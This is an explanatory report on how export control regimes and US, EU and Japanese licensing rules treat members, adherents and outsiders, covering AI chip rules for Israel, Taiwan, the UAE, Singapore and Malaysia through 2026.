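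Unusually, MTCR adherents can propose changes to the control list, but only members decide whether to adopt them. Brockmann and colleagues found that other contact depended on the willingness of individual chairs and members, and that officials in many non-member states did not know what adherence offered.

Adherence doesn't lead automatically to membership either. The NSG requires earlier adherence to its guidelines as one factor in an application, but its members must still agree unanimously to admit the applicant. All four MTCR adherents have faced political obstacles to membership. Türkiye has blocked Cyprus for years. Russia has refused to admit EU or NATO members since Bulgaria joined in 2004, a policy that covers Estonia and Latvia. Several members, including the United States, have opposed Kazakhstan, and American officials have cited weaknesses in its missile-related controls.

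Some governments therefore see adherence as second-class membership. Brockmann suggests that the regimes could attract more adherents by publicizing research on the economic benefits of export controls. In this research, states with comprehensive controls appear to have become more trusted partners in advanced technology trade. But this benefit would come from the controls themselves, so a country could get it without declaring adherence.

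### What American sanctions law means by "MTCR adherent"

Under American law, being an "MTCR adherent" can protect the foreign companies that supply a country's missile programme from penalties, which is much more useful to that country than a briefing. The U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* requires the president to penalise foreign companies that knowingly trade listed missile items if the trade helps a non-adherent country acquire or build missiles.

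The penalties depend on the item. For dual-use components and other less sensitive items, the company loses missile-related US government contracts and export licences for two years. For complete long-range missiles and their main subsystems, it loses all US government contracts and all licences for items on the US Munitions List for at least two years. If the trade contributed substantially to a missile programme in a non-adherent country, the president must also ban imports of the company's products for at least two years. The president can waive the penalties if he considers a waiver essential to national security.

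The law generally exempts two kinds of trade:

- exports that an adherent's laws authorise, unless the exporter obtained the authorisation by fraud;
- exports to an end user in an adherent country.

It also blocks or ends sanctions if an adherent takes enforcement action against the company that the United States finds comprehensive and satisfactory. An adherent's government can thus protect its companies from sanctions by licensing their exports or, if they break its rules, by prosecuting them.

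However, U.S. law defines an adherent differently from the regime. The U.S. Code counts every country that participates in the MTCR, but counts a non-member only if it controls missile technology to MTCR standards under an international understanding to which the United States is a party. A letter to the MTCR's contact point in Paris is enough for the regime to list a country as an adherent but, as the U.S. law is worded, not enough for this exemption.

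Congress narrowed the benefit in November 1999. An understanding that a country concludes with the United States after 1 January 2000 counts only if the country specifically agrees not to engage in the missile trade that the law penalises, or accepts that the United States may still impose sanctions over that trade. When American action makes a country an adherent, the president must also explain the decision to Congress, and the intelligence agencies must report any credible evidence that the country engaged in such trade in the previous two years.

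When a company sells missile components to a non-adherent country with its home government's permission, that permission will usually protect it from American sanctions if the government has an understanding with the United States from the 1990s. The permission gives no protection under the sanctions exemption if the government has only notified the MTCR. The company can also face sanctions if its government has a newer understanding that preserves the American right to impose them.

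### Israel and China

Israel and China both promised in the early 1990s to follow the MTCR's guidelines. The *Public Statement from the Plenary Meeting of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2014) invited non-members to make a formal declaration of adherence. Neither country has made one, so neither appears on the regime's list of adherents.

China agreed in 1992 to adhere to the MTCR, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017). The United States nevertheless imposed missile sanctions on Chinese entities in August 1993 over transfers to Pakistan. China applied for full membership in 2004. Russia supported its admission, but the United States and several other members opposed it, with American officials citing China's weak missile-related controls. China restated its commitment to the regime's goals in 2008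 but is still not a member.

Israel has no vote in the MTCR either, but the United States lets exporters send it some controlled goods without individual licences. Israel may have received this treatment because it kept its promise, because it is a close American security partner, or both. Washington had reason to distrust China's promise because of China's missile exports and the two countries' strategic rivalry. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot show how much a country's treatment depends on its export controls and how much on its relations with the United States.

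Israel's experience with the NSG is more informative. Israel has been an adherent since 2004, longer than any other country on the NSG's list. But the NSG's members generally sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to states that accept full-scope safeguards (international inspection of all their nuclear activities) or to the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel is outside the treaty and does not accept such inspections, and it has not received an exception for adhering.

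### Country Groups A:5 and A:6

Most of the licensing benefits that Israel, Singapore and Taiwan receive from the United States come through Country Group A:6. BIS itself chooses the destinations in A:5 and A:6, unlike those in the columns that track regime membership. Estonia and Latvia are in A:5, although neither belongs to the MTCR.

The two groups determine how exporters can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception that BIS created in 2011 for many controlled items. To use it, the exporter must tell the buyer which control list entry covers the item and obtain a written statement from the buyer before shipping. In it, the buyer acknowledges the limits on re-exporting the item and agrees to provide records if the US government asks for them.

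| | A:5 | A:6 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Germany, Japan, South Korea | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan |
| Reasons for control that STA can cover | Several, including national security, regional stability and nuclear non-proliferation | National security only |
| Items controlled for missile technology reasons | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Limits in individual list entries | Apply | Apply, and some entries exclude A:6 alone |

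If BIS controls a component only for national security reasons, an exporter may be able to send it to both South Korea and Singapore under STA. If BIS also controls the component for regional stability reasons, STA may still cover the sale to South Korea, but the sale to Singapore needs another exception or an individual licence. STA never covers items that BIS controls for missile technology reasons, so joining the MTCR doesn't allow a country to receive those items under STA.

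BIS placed its AI chip entry, 3A090, under regional stability controls, so those chips are not eligible for the A:6 version of STA. But A:6 status still mattered in October 2023, when BIS extended the licence requirement for the chips beyond China to three of the less favoured groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for destinations that were also in A:5 or A:6. Israel was in D:4, which covers missile concerns, but it was also in A:6, so exports to Israel were exempt from the new destination-based requirement. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in D:4 but not in A:5 or A:6, so exports to them needed a licence.

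Membership in Country Group A:6 did not guarantee equal treatment later. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule included Taiwan among its 18 favoured destinations but left out Israel and Singapore, which were also in A:6. In 2026 the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, although the UAE belonged to none of the export control regimes.

### India's route into A:5

India received the largest concession that any regime has given an outsider. It came from the NSG, which other countries formed in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device. In 1992 the group's members made full-scope safeguards a condition for new nuclear supplies to any country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. India could not meet this condition because it had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors.

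The United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation in July 2005. American officials then sought an exception for India, and the NSG's members adopted one in September 2008. The exception allowed members to supply India's civilian nuclear facilities under international safeguards while India's weapons programme continued outside those safeguards. India had promised to separate its civilian and weapons programmes, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and bring its export controls into line with the NSG's lists and guidelines.

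The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates India's formal declaration of adherence to 9 May 2016, more than seven years after the waiver. By January 2018 India had joined the other three regimes, but its application to the NSG had still not succeeded. BIS moved India from A:6 to A:5 anyway in August 2018, citing those three memberships and India's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States.

India's export controls were part of the deal, and it could hardly have joined three regimes without adopting their control lists. But several comparisons suggest that India's strategic alignment with the United States explains more of what it received.

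Pakistan declared its adherence to the NSG guidelines nine days after India did. Like India, it has nuclear weapons and is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has received no waiver. Its bids for NSG membership have also failed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Pakistan is an imperfect comparison because A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had given suppliers a strong reason to distrust its controls. Israel had no comparable smuggling scandal and adhered to the guidelines four years before India's waiver, but it received no waiver either.

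South Africa is a better comparison for STA. Like India, it belonged to three of the four regimes in 2018 (in its case the MTCR, the NSG and Wassenaar), but BIS left it in A:6. Mexico also belonged to three regimes, and it was in neither A:5 nor A:6 at the time. If the number of memberships had decided the matter, BIS would have treated all three countries the same. BIS may have judged India's enforcement to be better, but the defence partnership is a simpler explanation, and BIS cited it.

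The timing of India's memberships also suggests that politics mattered. India failed to enter the MTCR in 2015 and succeeded a year later. Brockmann and colleagues cite the failure as an example of how issues like bilateral disputes can affect admissions. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the end of a long diplomatic dispute with Italy, and China's absence from Wassenaar and the Australia Group, may have helped India join those two regimes. China belongs to the NSG and has opposed India's admission there.

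The United States could put India in A:5 by changing its own regulations, but it could not get India into the NSG without China's consent. A country that wants easier access to American technology may gain more from a good relationship with Washington than from joining a regime, but it also depends more heavily on that relationship lasting.

### General licences in the EU and Japan

The EU's closest equivalent to STA is a general export authorisation, a licence that the EU grants in advance to any exporter who meets its conditions. The broadest, EU001, covers most items on the EU's dual-use list. As adopted in the EU's 2021 regulation, it applies to exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States.

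This list doesn't match regime membership either. Iceland is outside Wassenaar, but EU001 covers exports of most Wassenaar items to it. South Korea, Argentina and Türkiye belong to all four regimes but aren't on the list. Exports to them can use EU002, a separate authorisation that covers far fewer items.

Under authorisation EU007, the EU also lets companies share certain controlled software and technology with their own subsidiaries in some countries outside every regime, including Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. A European manufacturer can use EU007 to send eligible technical files to its engineers in Singapore for product development, but not to sell those files to an unrelated Singaporean company or to ship physical goods.

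Japan relies more on regime membership, but it too makes political choices. Its most favoured destinations are in Group A, which was known as the "white list" until 2019. Exporters can send many listed items to Group A under a broad general licence, and Japan's catch-all controls do not apply there. Every country in the group belongs to all four regimes, but Japan has not included Türkiye and Ukraine, which also belong to all four.

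Japan removed South Korea from Group A in August 2019. The month before, it had begun requiring individual licences for three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. Japanese officials cited weaknesses in South Korea's catch-all controls and a lack of consultation between the two governments. South Korea called the measures retaliation for court rulings that had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for wartime forced labour.

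Both explanations may be partly true, but the timing of the restoration fits South Korea's better. South Korea strengthened its catch-all law in 2020, yet Japan kept it out of Group A for three more years. Japan lifted the restrictions on the three chemicals in March 2023, after the two countries' leaders met to repair relations, and restored South Korea to Group A in July. South Korea belonged to all four regimes throughout the dispute.

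## Does matching American controls bring licence-free trade?

A country that matches American export controls can receive some American goods without a licence, but AI chips are not among them. BIS created this exception, called License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), in September 2024. By that December, 14 countries had qualified for at least one item, and all belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

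Three other American rules from the following months, on chipmaking equipment, AI chips and chip design companies, also favoured some countries over others. The last two favoured Taiwan and none favoured Israel, although both countries are outside Wassenaar.

### How License Exception IEC works

The exception comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printers, and related software and technology. The relevant regime had not listed these items, but several of the United States' partners had adopted similar controls, and the United States issued the rule after long discussions with them.

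The rule required a licence to export the items to any country, including close allies. It also ruled out most licence exceptions, including Strategic Trade Authorization, so being in Country Group A:5 or A:6 no longer helped. But IEC lifted the new requirement for countries that had equivalent controls of their own.

An American exporter starts with the item's entry in the control list, which states whether licence exception IEC is available. Most of the new entries have a 9 after the letter, as in 3A901. The exporter then looks up the item in a chart on BIS's website. If the chart lists the destination beside the item, the exporter can ship without an individual licence. Companies in the listed countries can also use the exception to re-export the item to one another.

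If the destination is not on the chart, the exporter normally has to apply for a licence, and the Country Groups determine how officials review the application. BIS presumes approval for group A:1, which is mostly Wassenaar members. It presumes refusal for groups D:1 and D:5, and decides case by case for all other destinations.

Suppose an American company wanted to export a metal 3D printer on the day the rule took effect. It could ship to Italy without a licence because Italy was on the chart for that item. Germany was not on the chart, so the company needed a licence to ship there, but could expect to get one. It also needed a licence for Singapore, with no presumption of approval or denial, and for China, where it would probably be refused. Being on the chart would therefore have helped Singapore more than Germany, for which it would mainly have saved time and paperwork.

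### Who judges whether controls are equivalent?

BIS decides whether a country's controls match the American ones by whether it has implemented "equivalent technical parameters" that "substantially align" with them. This standard concerns what the country's control list covers and does not mention how many licences the country refuses or how often its officers inspect cargo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the results in its chart *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). At launch the chart named eight foreign countries, of which only Italy and the United Kingdom qualified for every item. BIS added Denmark and Finland and extended Japan's eligibility on 17 September, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligiblity Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024). It added Norway in November, and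 the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia in December. BIS's page on licence exceptions links to the edition of 2 December 2024.

The table compares that edition with the first for four of the items.

| Item | On the chart at launch | Added by 2 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Metal 3D printers (2B910) | Italy, UK | Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Quantum computers (4A906) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia |
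| Certain machines for etching chips (3B001.c.1.a) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors (3E905) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia |

Because BIS compares controls item by item, a country can qualify for a machine but not for its software. Spain is on the chart for quantum computers (4A906) but not for the related software (4D906). The chart lists items, countries and dates but no reasons, so it does not show what a missing country would have to change.

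The table may also contain mistakes. In the December edition from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the row for one type of etching software adds France, which was already listed there, while the rows for the corresponding machines add Slovenia. An exporter with a Slovenian customer could ship the machine without a licence but would have to ask BIS about the software.

Wassenaar membership was not enough to get a country onto the chart. South Korea belongs to all four regimes and India to three, but neither appeared in either edition. The rule didn't require membership either, so a non-member could in principle have qualified. But the items were not on the regimes' lists, so a non-member that had copied only those lists had no matching controls. It would have had to copy them from the United States or one of its partners. The absence of non-members from the chart therefore doesn't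 show that BIS would reject one.

The same BIS rule did help some non-members, regardless of their own controls. It includes a general licence for gate-all-around transistor technology, which chipmakers use for their most advanced chips. Under this licence, certain companies in A:5 and A:6 destinations can keep receiving the technology for work that had begun by 6 September 2024, if they meet conditions such as annual reporting. Eligible companies in Israel, Singapore and Taiwan could therefore continue existing projects without waiting for their governments to adopt new controls.

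### The exclusions for chipmaking equipment

Three months later BIS extended its reach over chipmaking equipment that companies make outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two foreign direct product rules:

- The first covers certain advanced machines that are going to Macau or a D:5 destination such as China.
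- The second covers a much wider range of machines if the deal involves a company marked "footnote 5" on the US Entity List. BIS uses this mark for companies that it links to China's production of advanced chips.

BIS argues that chip factories almost everywhere use American tools, and it tells sellers to treat any chip inside a machine as a sign that its rules cover the machine. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules affect virtually all chipmaking equipment in the world.

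BIS then excluded a list of countries from much of this, on the grounds that their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as Wassenaar, and have the authority to control the most important machines. The press reported at the time that Japan and the Netherlands were exempt, and that equipment makers in Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan would be subject to the rules.

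Four of those five places belong to no regime, so the membership ground fits them, but it does not fit South Korea. South Korea may have fallen short on its actual controls. The IEC chart offers some support for this. Japan had qualified for etching machines in September and the Netherlands on 2 December, the day the equipment rule took effect, but South Korea had not qualified at all.

Companies exporting from a country that is not on the list also do not need an American licence under the first rule if that country has implemented equivalent controls on the machines. This exemption excludes companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a D:5 country. Taiwan could therefore free its equipment makers from the licence requirement by matching the American entries, without joining Wassenaar.

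For sales to footnote 5 companies, the seller's location matters more.

| Where the seller exports from | American licence for a sale to a footnote 5 company |
|---|---|
| A country on the exclusion list | Generally not needed |
| Another A:5 country, such as South Korea | Needed for one category of equipment (3B993), if the country has no equivalent control on it |
| Anywhere else, such as Taiwan, Israel, Singapore or Malaysia | Needed for most of the equipment covered, but only for 3B993 if the seller's parent company is in a country on the exclusion list |

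South Korea thus got better terms than Taiwan because BIS had put South Korea in A:5. Terms can also differ between companies in the same country. Suppose two companies in Malaysia sell the same machine, which is not in category 3B993, to a footnote 5 factory in China. The Malaysian-owned company needs an American licence, but the one with a Japanese parent does not. Malaysian law treats the two sales alike, so the difference cannot come from whether Malaysia has copied American controls.

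Even for Japan, the exclusion does not bring licence-free trade, because a Japanese company still needs its own government's permission to sell a machine covered by Japan's export controls.

### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to offering easier trade in AI chips themselves. It required a licence worldwide for the most powerful chips. It also sorted countries into three tiers that determined how they could obtain them (Miller & Chevalier, 2026).

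Wassenaar membership clearly correlated with a place in the top tier, but it did not decide which countries got one. Of the 18 foreign destinations that Wiley Rein lists, 17 are Wassenaar members and the other is Taiwan. Wassenaar has 41 members besides the United States, so 24 were left out. Russia might have been excluded even if membership had been the test, but the 24 also include Poland and Switzerland, which belong to all four regimes.

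Matching American controls does not explain the list well either. Slovenia's controls on quantum computers had matched American ones closely enough for it to join the IEC chart about six weeks earlier, but it was not in the top tier. Taiwan was, even though it was not on the chart. The comparison is limited because the chart does not cover AI chips, and Slovenia's controls on those could have been weaker than its controls on quantum computers. Still, Taiwan's place is easier to explain by its factories, which the American chip industry depends on, and by its relations with Washington.

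The tiers would have mattered most to companies that build data centres. According to JD Supra, a company headquartered in the top tier could apply for a "universal" authorisation, which let it install advanced chips at approved sites almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Companies from the middle tier could apply only for a "national" one. A Taiwanese cloud company could therefore have built in Poland under a universal authorisation, which was not open to Polish companies.

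None of this came into use, because the Commerce Department dropped the rule before companies had to comply. BIS formally removed the tiers and the related authorisations from its regulations in November 2026, according to National Law Review.

### Chip designers from Taiwan and Israel

Taiwan kept its advantage in a separate rule about foundries, which make chips for other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a foundry often cannot tell how powerful the product made from a customer's design will be. The customer may lie, or may send the chip to a separate packaging company that builds it into something above the American thresholds. Some contracts forbid the foundry to analyse the design file.

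BIS therefore told foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips under entry 3A090.a. They need a licence to send such a chip anywhere in the world unless they can overcome the presumption. One way to overcome it is to have a trusted designer as the customer, and the rule sets out two kinds of trusted designer.

An approved designer is a company on a list published by BIS. According to ArentFox Schiff, the designer must apply with details of its ownership and products and agree to on-site reviews by BIS. A government committee then decides on the application.

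An authorised designer qualifies through its location and does not appear on any list. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in an A:1 or A:5 destination, and neither it nor its ultimate parent company may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The A:1 criterion favours Wassenaar members, and the A:5 criterion favours countries that BIS has selected. Taiwan is in neither group, so BIS added it by name.

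Israel belongs to neither group, and BIS did not add it. This mattered less at first, because a foundry or an approved packaging company could also overcome the presumption by attesting to the finished chip's characteristics. Some people were unsure whether BIS was still applying the rule. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman asked BIS in August to make clear that the rule remained in effect.

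The November 2026 rule tightened the requirements in two ways, according to National Law Review. It narrowed the use of attestations for designers from groups D:1, D:4 (which includes Israel) and D:5 and from the five countries newly subject to chip licences. It also added a separate licence requirement, for every destination, on advanced 3A090.a chips made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that are not already approved.

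Suppose an Israeli company and a Taiwanese company each design an advanced chip for cars and order it from the same foundry in Taiwan. Only the Taiwanese company can count as an authorised designer, so unless BIS has approved the Israeli company, the foundry has to presume that the Israeli car chip is an AI chip and get a licence before shipping it.

The two governments' control lists do not explain this difference, because the test for authorised designers depends only on where the company is. Israel uses the Wassenaar dual-use list, and Taiwan uses one modelled on the EU's. Under that test, designers from India can qualify through A:5, and designers from the UAE, which entered the group in 2026, apparently can too.

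Taiwan's advantage is also temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) extended the deadline for applying to become an approved designer to 31 December 2026, after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days. A Taiwanese designer will eventually need BIS to approve it as a company, as an Israeli one does now. Until then it can keep ordering chips, while an unapproved Israeli competitor has to wait.

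### Tests of equivalence and lists of names

Only License Exception IEC made equivalent controls the main condition for a benefit. The equipment rule of December 2024 accepted equivalent controls as an alternative to being on its exclusion list. The other two rules relied on political selection, although the rule for designers also gave weight to Wassenaar membership.

| Rule | Does it test for equivalent controls? | South Korea | Taiwan | Israel |
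|---|---|---|---|---|
| License Exception IEC (chart of December 2024) | Yes, item by item | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Exclusions for chipmaking equipment | Yes, as an alternative to the list | Not excluded, but better terms through A:5 | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule | No | Included | Included | Left out |
| Authorised chip designers | No | Can qualify | Can qualify | Cannot qualify |

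South Korea and Taiwan did better when American officials chose countries directly than when they compared other countries' controls with their own. A government in that position has little reason to copy a difficult list of quantum or chipmaking items in the hope of a reward. Israel might have more reason, since it was left out of both selections, but IEC would not help its chip designers.

IEC would not help a country that imports AI chips either. Malaysia's directive of July 2025 uses the same main threshold, a TPP of 4,800, as the American entry for these chips, 3A090. But IEC does not cover 3A090, so matching the threshold could not exempt Malaysia's imports from American licence requirements. Sixteen months after the directive, BIS introduced a licence requirement for AI chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the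 Commerce Secretary can extend the requirement to more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Matching controls may still help a country in individual licence decisions. According to National Law Review, when BIS reviews applications for the five countries, it considers how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. This test is broader than the one in IEC, which is based only on technical parameters. Malaysia's threshold of 4,800 might satisfy the IEC test if BIS ever extended that test to AI chips, even though Malaysia's directive arguably applies only when the exporter suspects a weapons-related use. The EU requires a licence whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips, but its threshold of 6,000 might fail the same test.

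## Why were AI chip rules eased for the UAE in 2026 and tightened for Singapore and Malaysia?

In July 2026 the United States began letting the UAE's government and ten named companies receive AI chips without a licence. Four months later it began requiring licences for most AI chips going to Singapore and Malaysia. None of the three countries belongs to an export control regime, but all three had export control laws. Malaysia had also introduced a permit rule for AI chips, and Singapore had charged three people over server shipments.

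From late 2023, American exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, while most companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy them without one. By the end of November 2026, exports to ordinary local companies in all three countries required a licence. In the UAE, however, the government and two favoured local companies could get chips without one, and other companies could join them through a set procedure.

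### The UAE's approved list

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July and removed the UAE from two less favoured country groups, D:3 (for concerns about chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (for missile concerns). An American manufacturer can now use the licence exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile controls at an Emirati arms fair, which it could not do while the UAE was in those groups.

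BIS also moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members can normally receive many controlled goods under the licence exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, calls this designation unique because the UAE belongs to none of the four multilateral export control regimes. BIS trusts the state in most A:5 countries, but in the UAE it vets recipients by name and publishes the results in a list, Supplement No. 8.

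| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Any other company | No | No | Not applicable |

The approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. The Ministry of Defence can receive a rack of H100s without a licence, but a state-owned airline cannot. G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again, though Squire Patton Boggs points out that the rule does not define the term. BIS promised another Emirati company, MGX, only to look favourably on licence applications for semiconductors and servers.

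Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS says it will consider American security and foreign policy interests and the company's compliance record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) nevertheless calls the procedure "undefined" and expects limited near-term benefits for some private companies.

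BIS expects the changes to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. That number is a poor measure of the changes' value, because a single application can cover a large number of chips.

### What the UAE gave in return

BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), gives different grounds for the UAE's A:5 status and for its access to chips. It justifies the A:5 status by the UAE's military partnership with the United States, which named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and by the UAE's commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology. BIS also praised Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, which it mentions in the rule after describing the two countries' cooperation against Iran and its allies.

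The UAE's access to chips followed from an AI cooperation framework it signed with the United States in May 2025. According to BIS, the UAE had reaffirmed its investment promises under that framework, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS puts the UAE's existing direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion.

The export control promises are much vaguer. BIS refers to a "commitment to implementing effective export controls" but does not quote the commitment, date it or list any steps that the UAE must take. Another government could not copy such a promise, and outsiders cannot check whether the UAE is keeping it. BIS does say that the UAE's existing system covers imports, exports and transshipments of military, chemical, biological, missile and nuclear items and "other sensitive items", and that a BIS export control officer in the country works with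 the local authorities. AI chips could only come under "other sensitive items".

The most specific public promise about Chinese technology came from a company, G42, which had worked with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips. Under a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft in 2024, G42 agreed to use American technology instead, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*.

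### Why the November rule mentions the UAE again

Two law firms describe the UAE's position under the November 2026 rule differently. Holland & Knight lists the UAE among the destinations with a new licence requirement for AI chips, with an exception for preapproved recipients. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the UAE keeps the treatment it had under the July rule.

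Until July, chip exports to the UAE needed licences because the country was in Country Group D:4. American regulations also still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, but BIS enforced it only for some destinations. When BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, it announced that it would keep enforcing this requirement there, except for approved recipients. It also named the UAE in a separate requirement for less powerful chips.

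In November BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with one for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that exempts A:5 countries. The UAE would have escaped the requirement for the most powerful chips if BIS had not named it separately. The clause naming the UAE therefore seems to be a new legal basis for a restriction already in force.

Controls on how chips are used still apply when the recipient is on the approved list. An exporter that knew G42 would rent 800 H100s to a company in Beijing would still need a licence under the November control on data centres that serve Chinese customers.

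### What Malaysia and Singapore had already done

Malaysia tightened its AI chip rules while the United States was preparing to restrict chip shipments to it. On 4 July 2025, Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* described a draft US rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. That month, President Trump also announced a 25 percent tariff on Malaysian goods. On 14 July, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, issued the AI chip directive that Malaysia still applies.

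Evertiq's *Malaysia imposes trade permits for AI chips of US origin* (2025) reports that the ministry announced a permit requirement for American chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, wrote that the permits applied to chips "entering or leaving" the country, which is too broad because ordinary imports don't need a permit.

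An analyst at TA Securities told Wong that the ministry was trying to keep Malaysia from becoming a target of American chip controls, and the dates fit his explanation. The ministry said it aimed to close regulatory gaps. A month before the directive, it had begun examining reports that a Chinese company was training language models on Nvidia servers in Malaysia, but the directive would not have stopped that company because its chips stayed in the country.

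Singapore relied on criminal investigations. In February 2025 its police and customs service began investigating several companies over possible false declarations in server purchases, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. One was Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. In June 2025 Singapore cooperated in an American on-site check at Megaspeed. Officials use such checks to see whether delivered goods are where the buyer said they would be.

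Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server maker Super Micro, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports an allegation that Megaspeed passed over $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The alleged diversion is larger than the purchases, so the figures must cover different periods or companies, or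 one is wrong.

At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in 2026 and found unused server racks without the chips. Ang writes that this suggests nobody had ever installed the chips there. On 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips from Malaysia and, if so, whether lawfully. Chips that left before the July 2025 directive may not have needed a Malaysian permit.

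By then the case was a political scandal in the United States. Press reports in early November linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and he resigned on 12 November. The Commerce Department announced its new chip rule four days later. The following week the United States trade-blacklisted Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Nvidia said it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

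### The licence requirement for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says the five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Only Brazil belongs to any export control regime. According to The Tech Portal, an earlier press report also listed South Africa and Norway, which both belong to Wassenaar. If that report was accurate, regime membership did not keep a country off an early version of the list.

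Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explained the choice in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He said the four Asian countries had served as hubs for chips on their way to China or for computing power that Chinese AI companies rented. Thailand, for example, hosted the servers on which Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, according to the White House. Fedasiuk called Brazil "the outlier" and said he didn't follow it closely, but suggested that its weaker rules on disclosing who runs a company might have worried American officials.

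The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report that lists every party and its parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity, the computing performance and the date of each shipment. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned competitor would need one for the same chips.

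The table compares the terms for the most powerful AI chips, assuming the recipient does not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

| Recipient | In the UAE | In Singapore or Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | No licence | Licence needed |
| Local company | Licence needed, except for G42 and Core42 | Licence needed |
| Subsidiary of a US company | No licence for the eight named companies | No licence for any US company, with monthly reports |
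| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed | Licence needed |

Some American companies get better terms in Singapore than in the UAE. Digital Realty, an American data-centre company, was not among the eight that BIS named in July. It would need BIS approval or a licence to receive the chips in the UAE, while in Singapore the exporter would only have to submit monthly reports.

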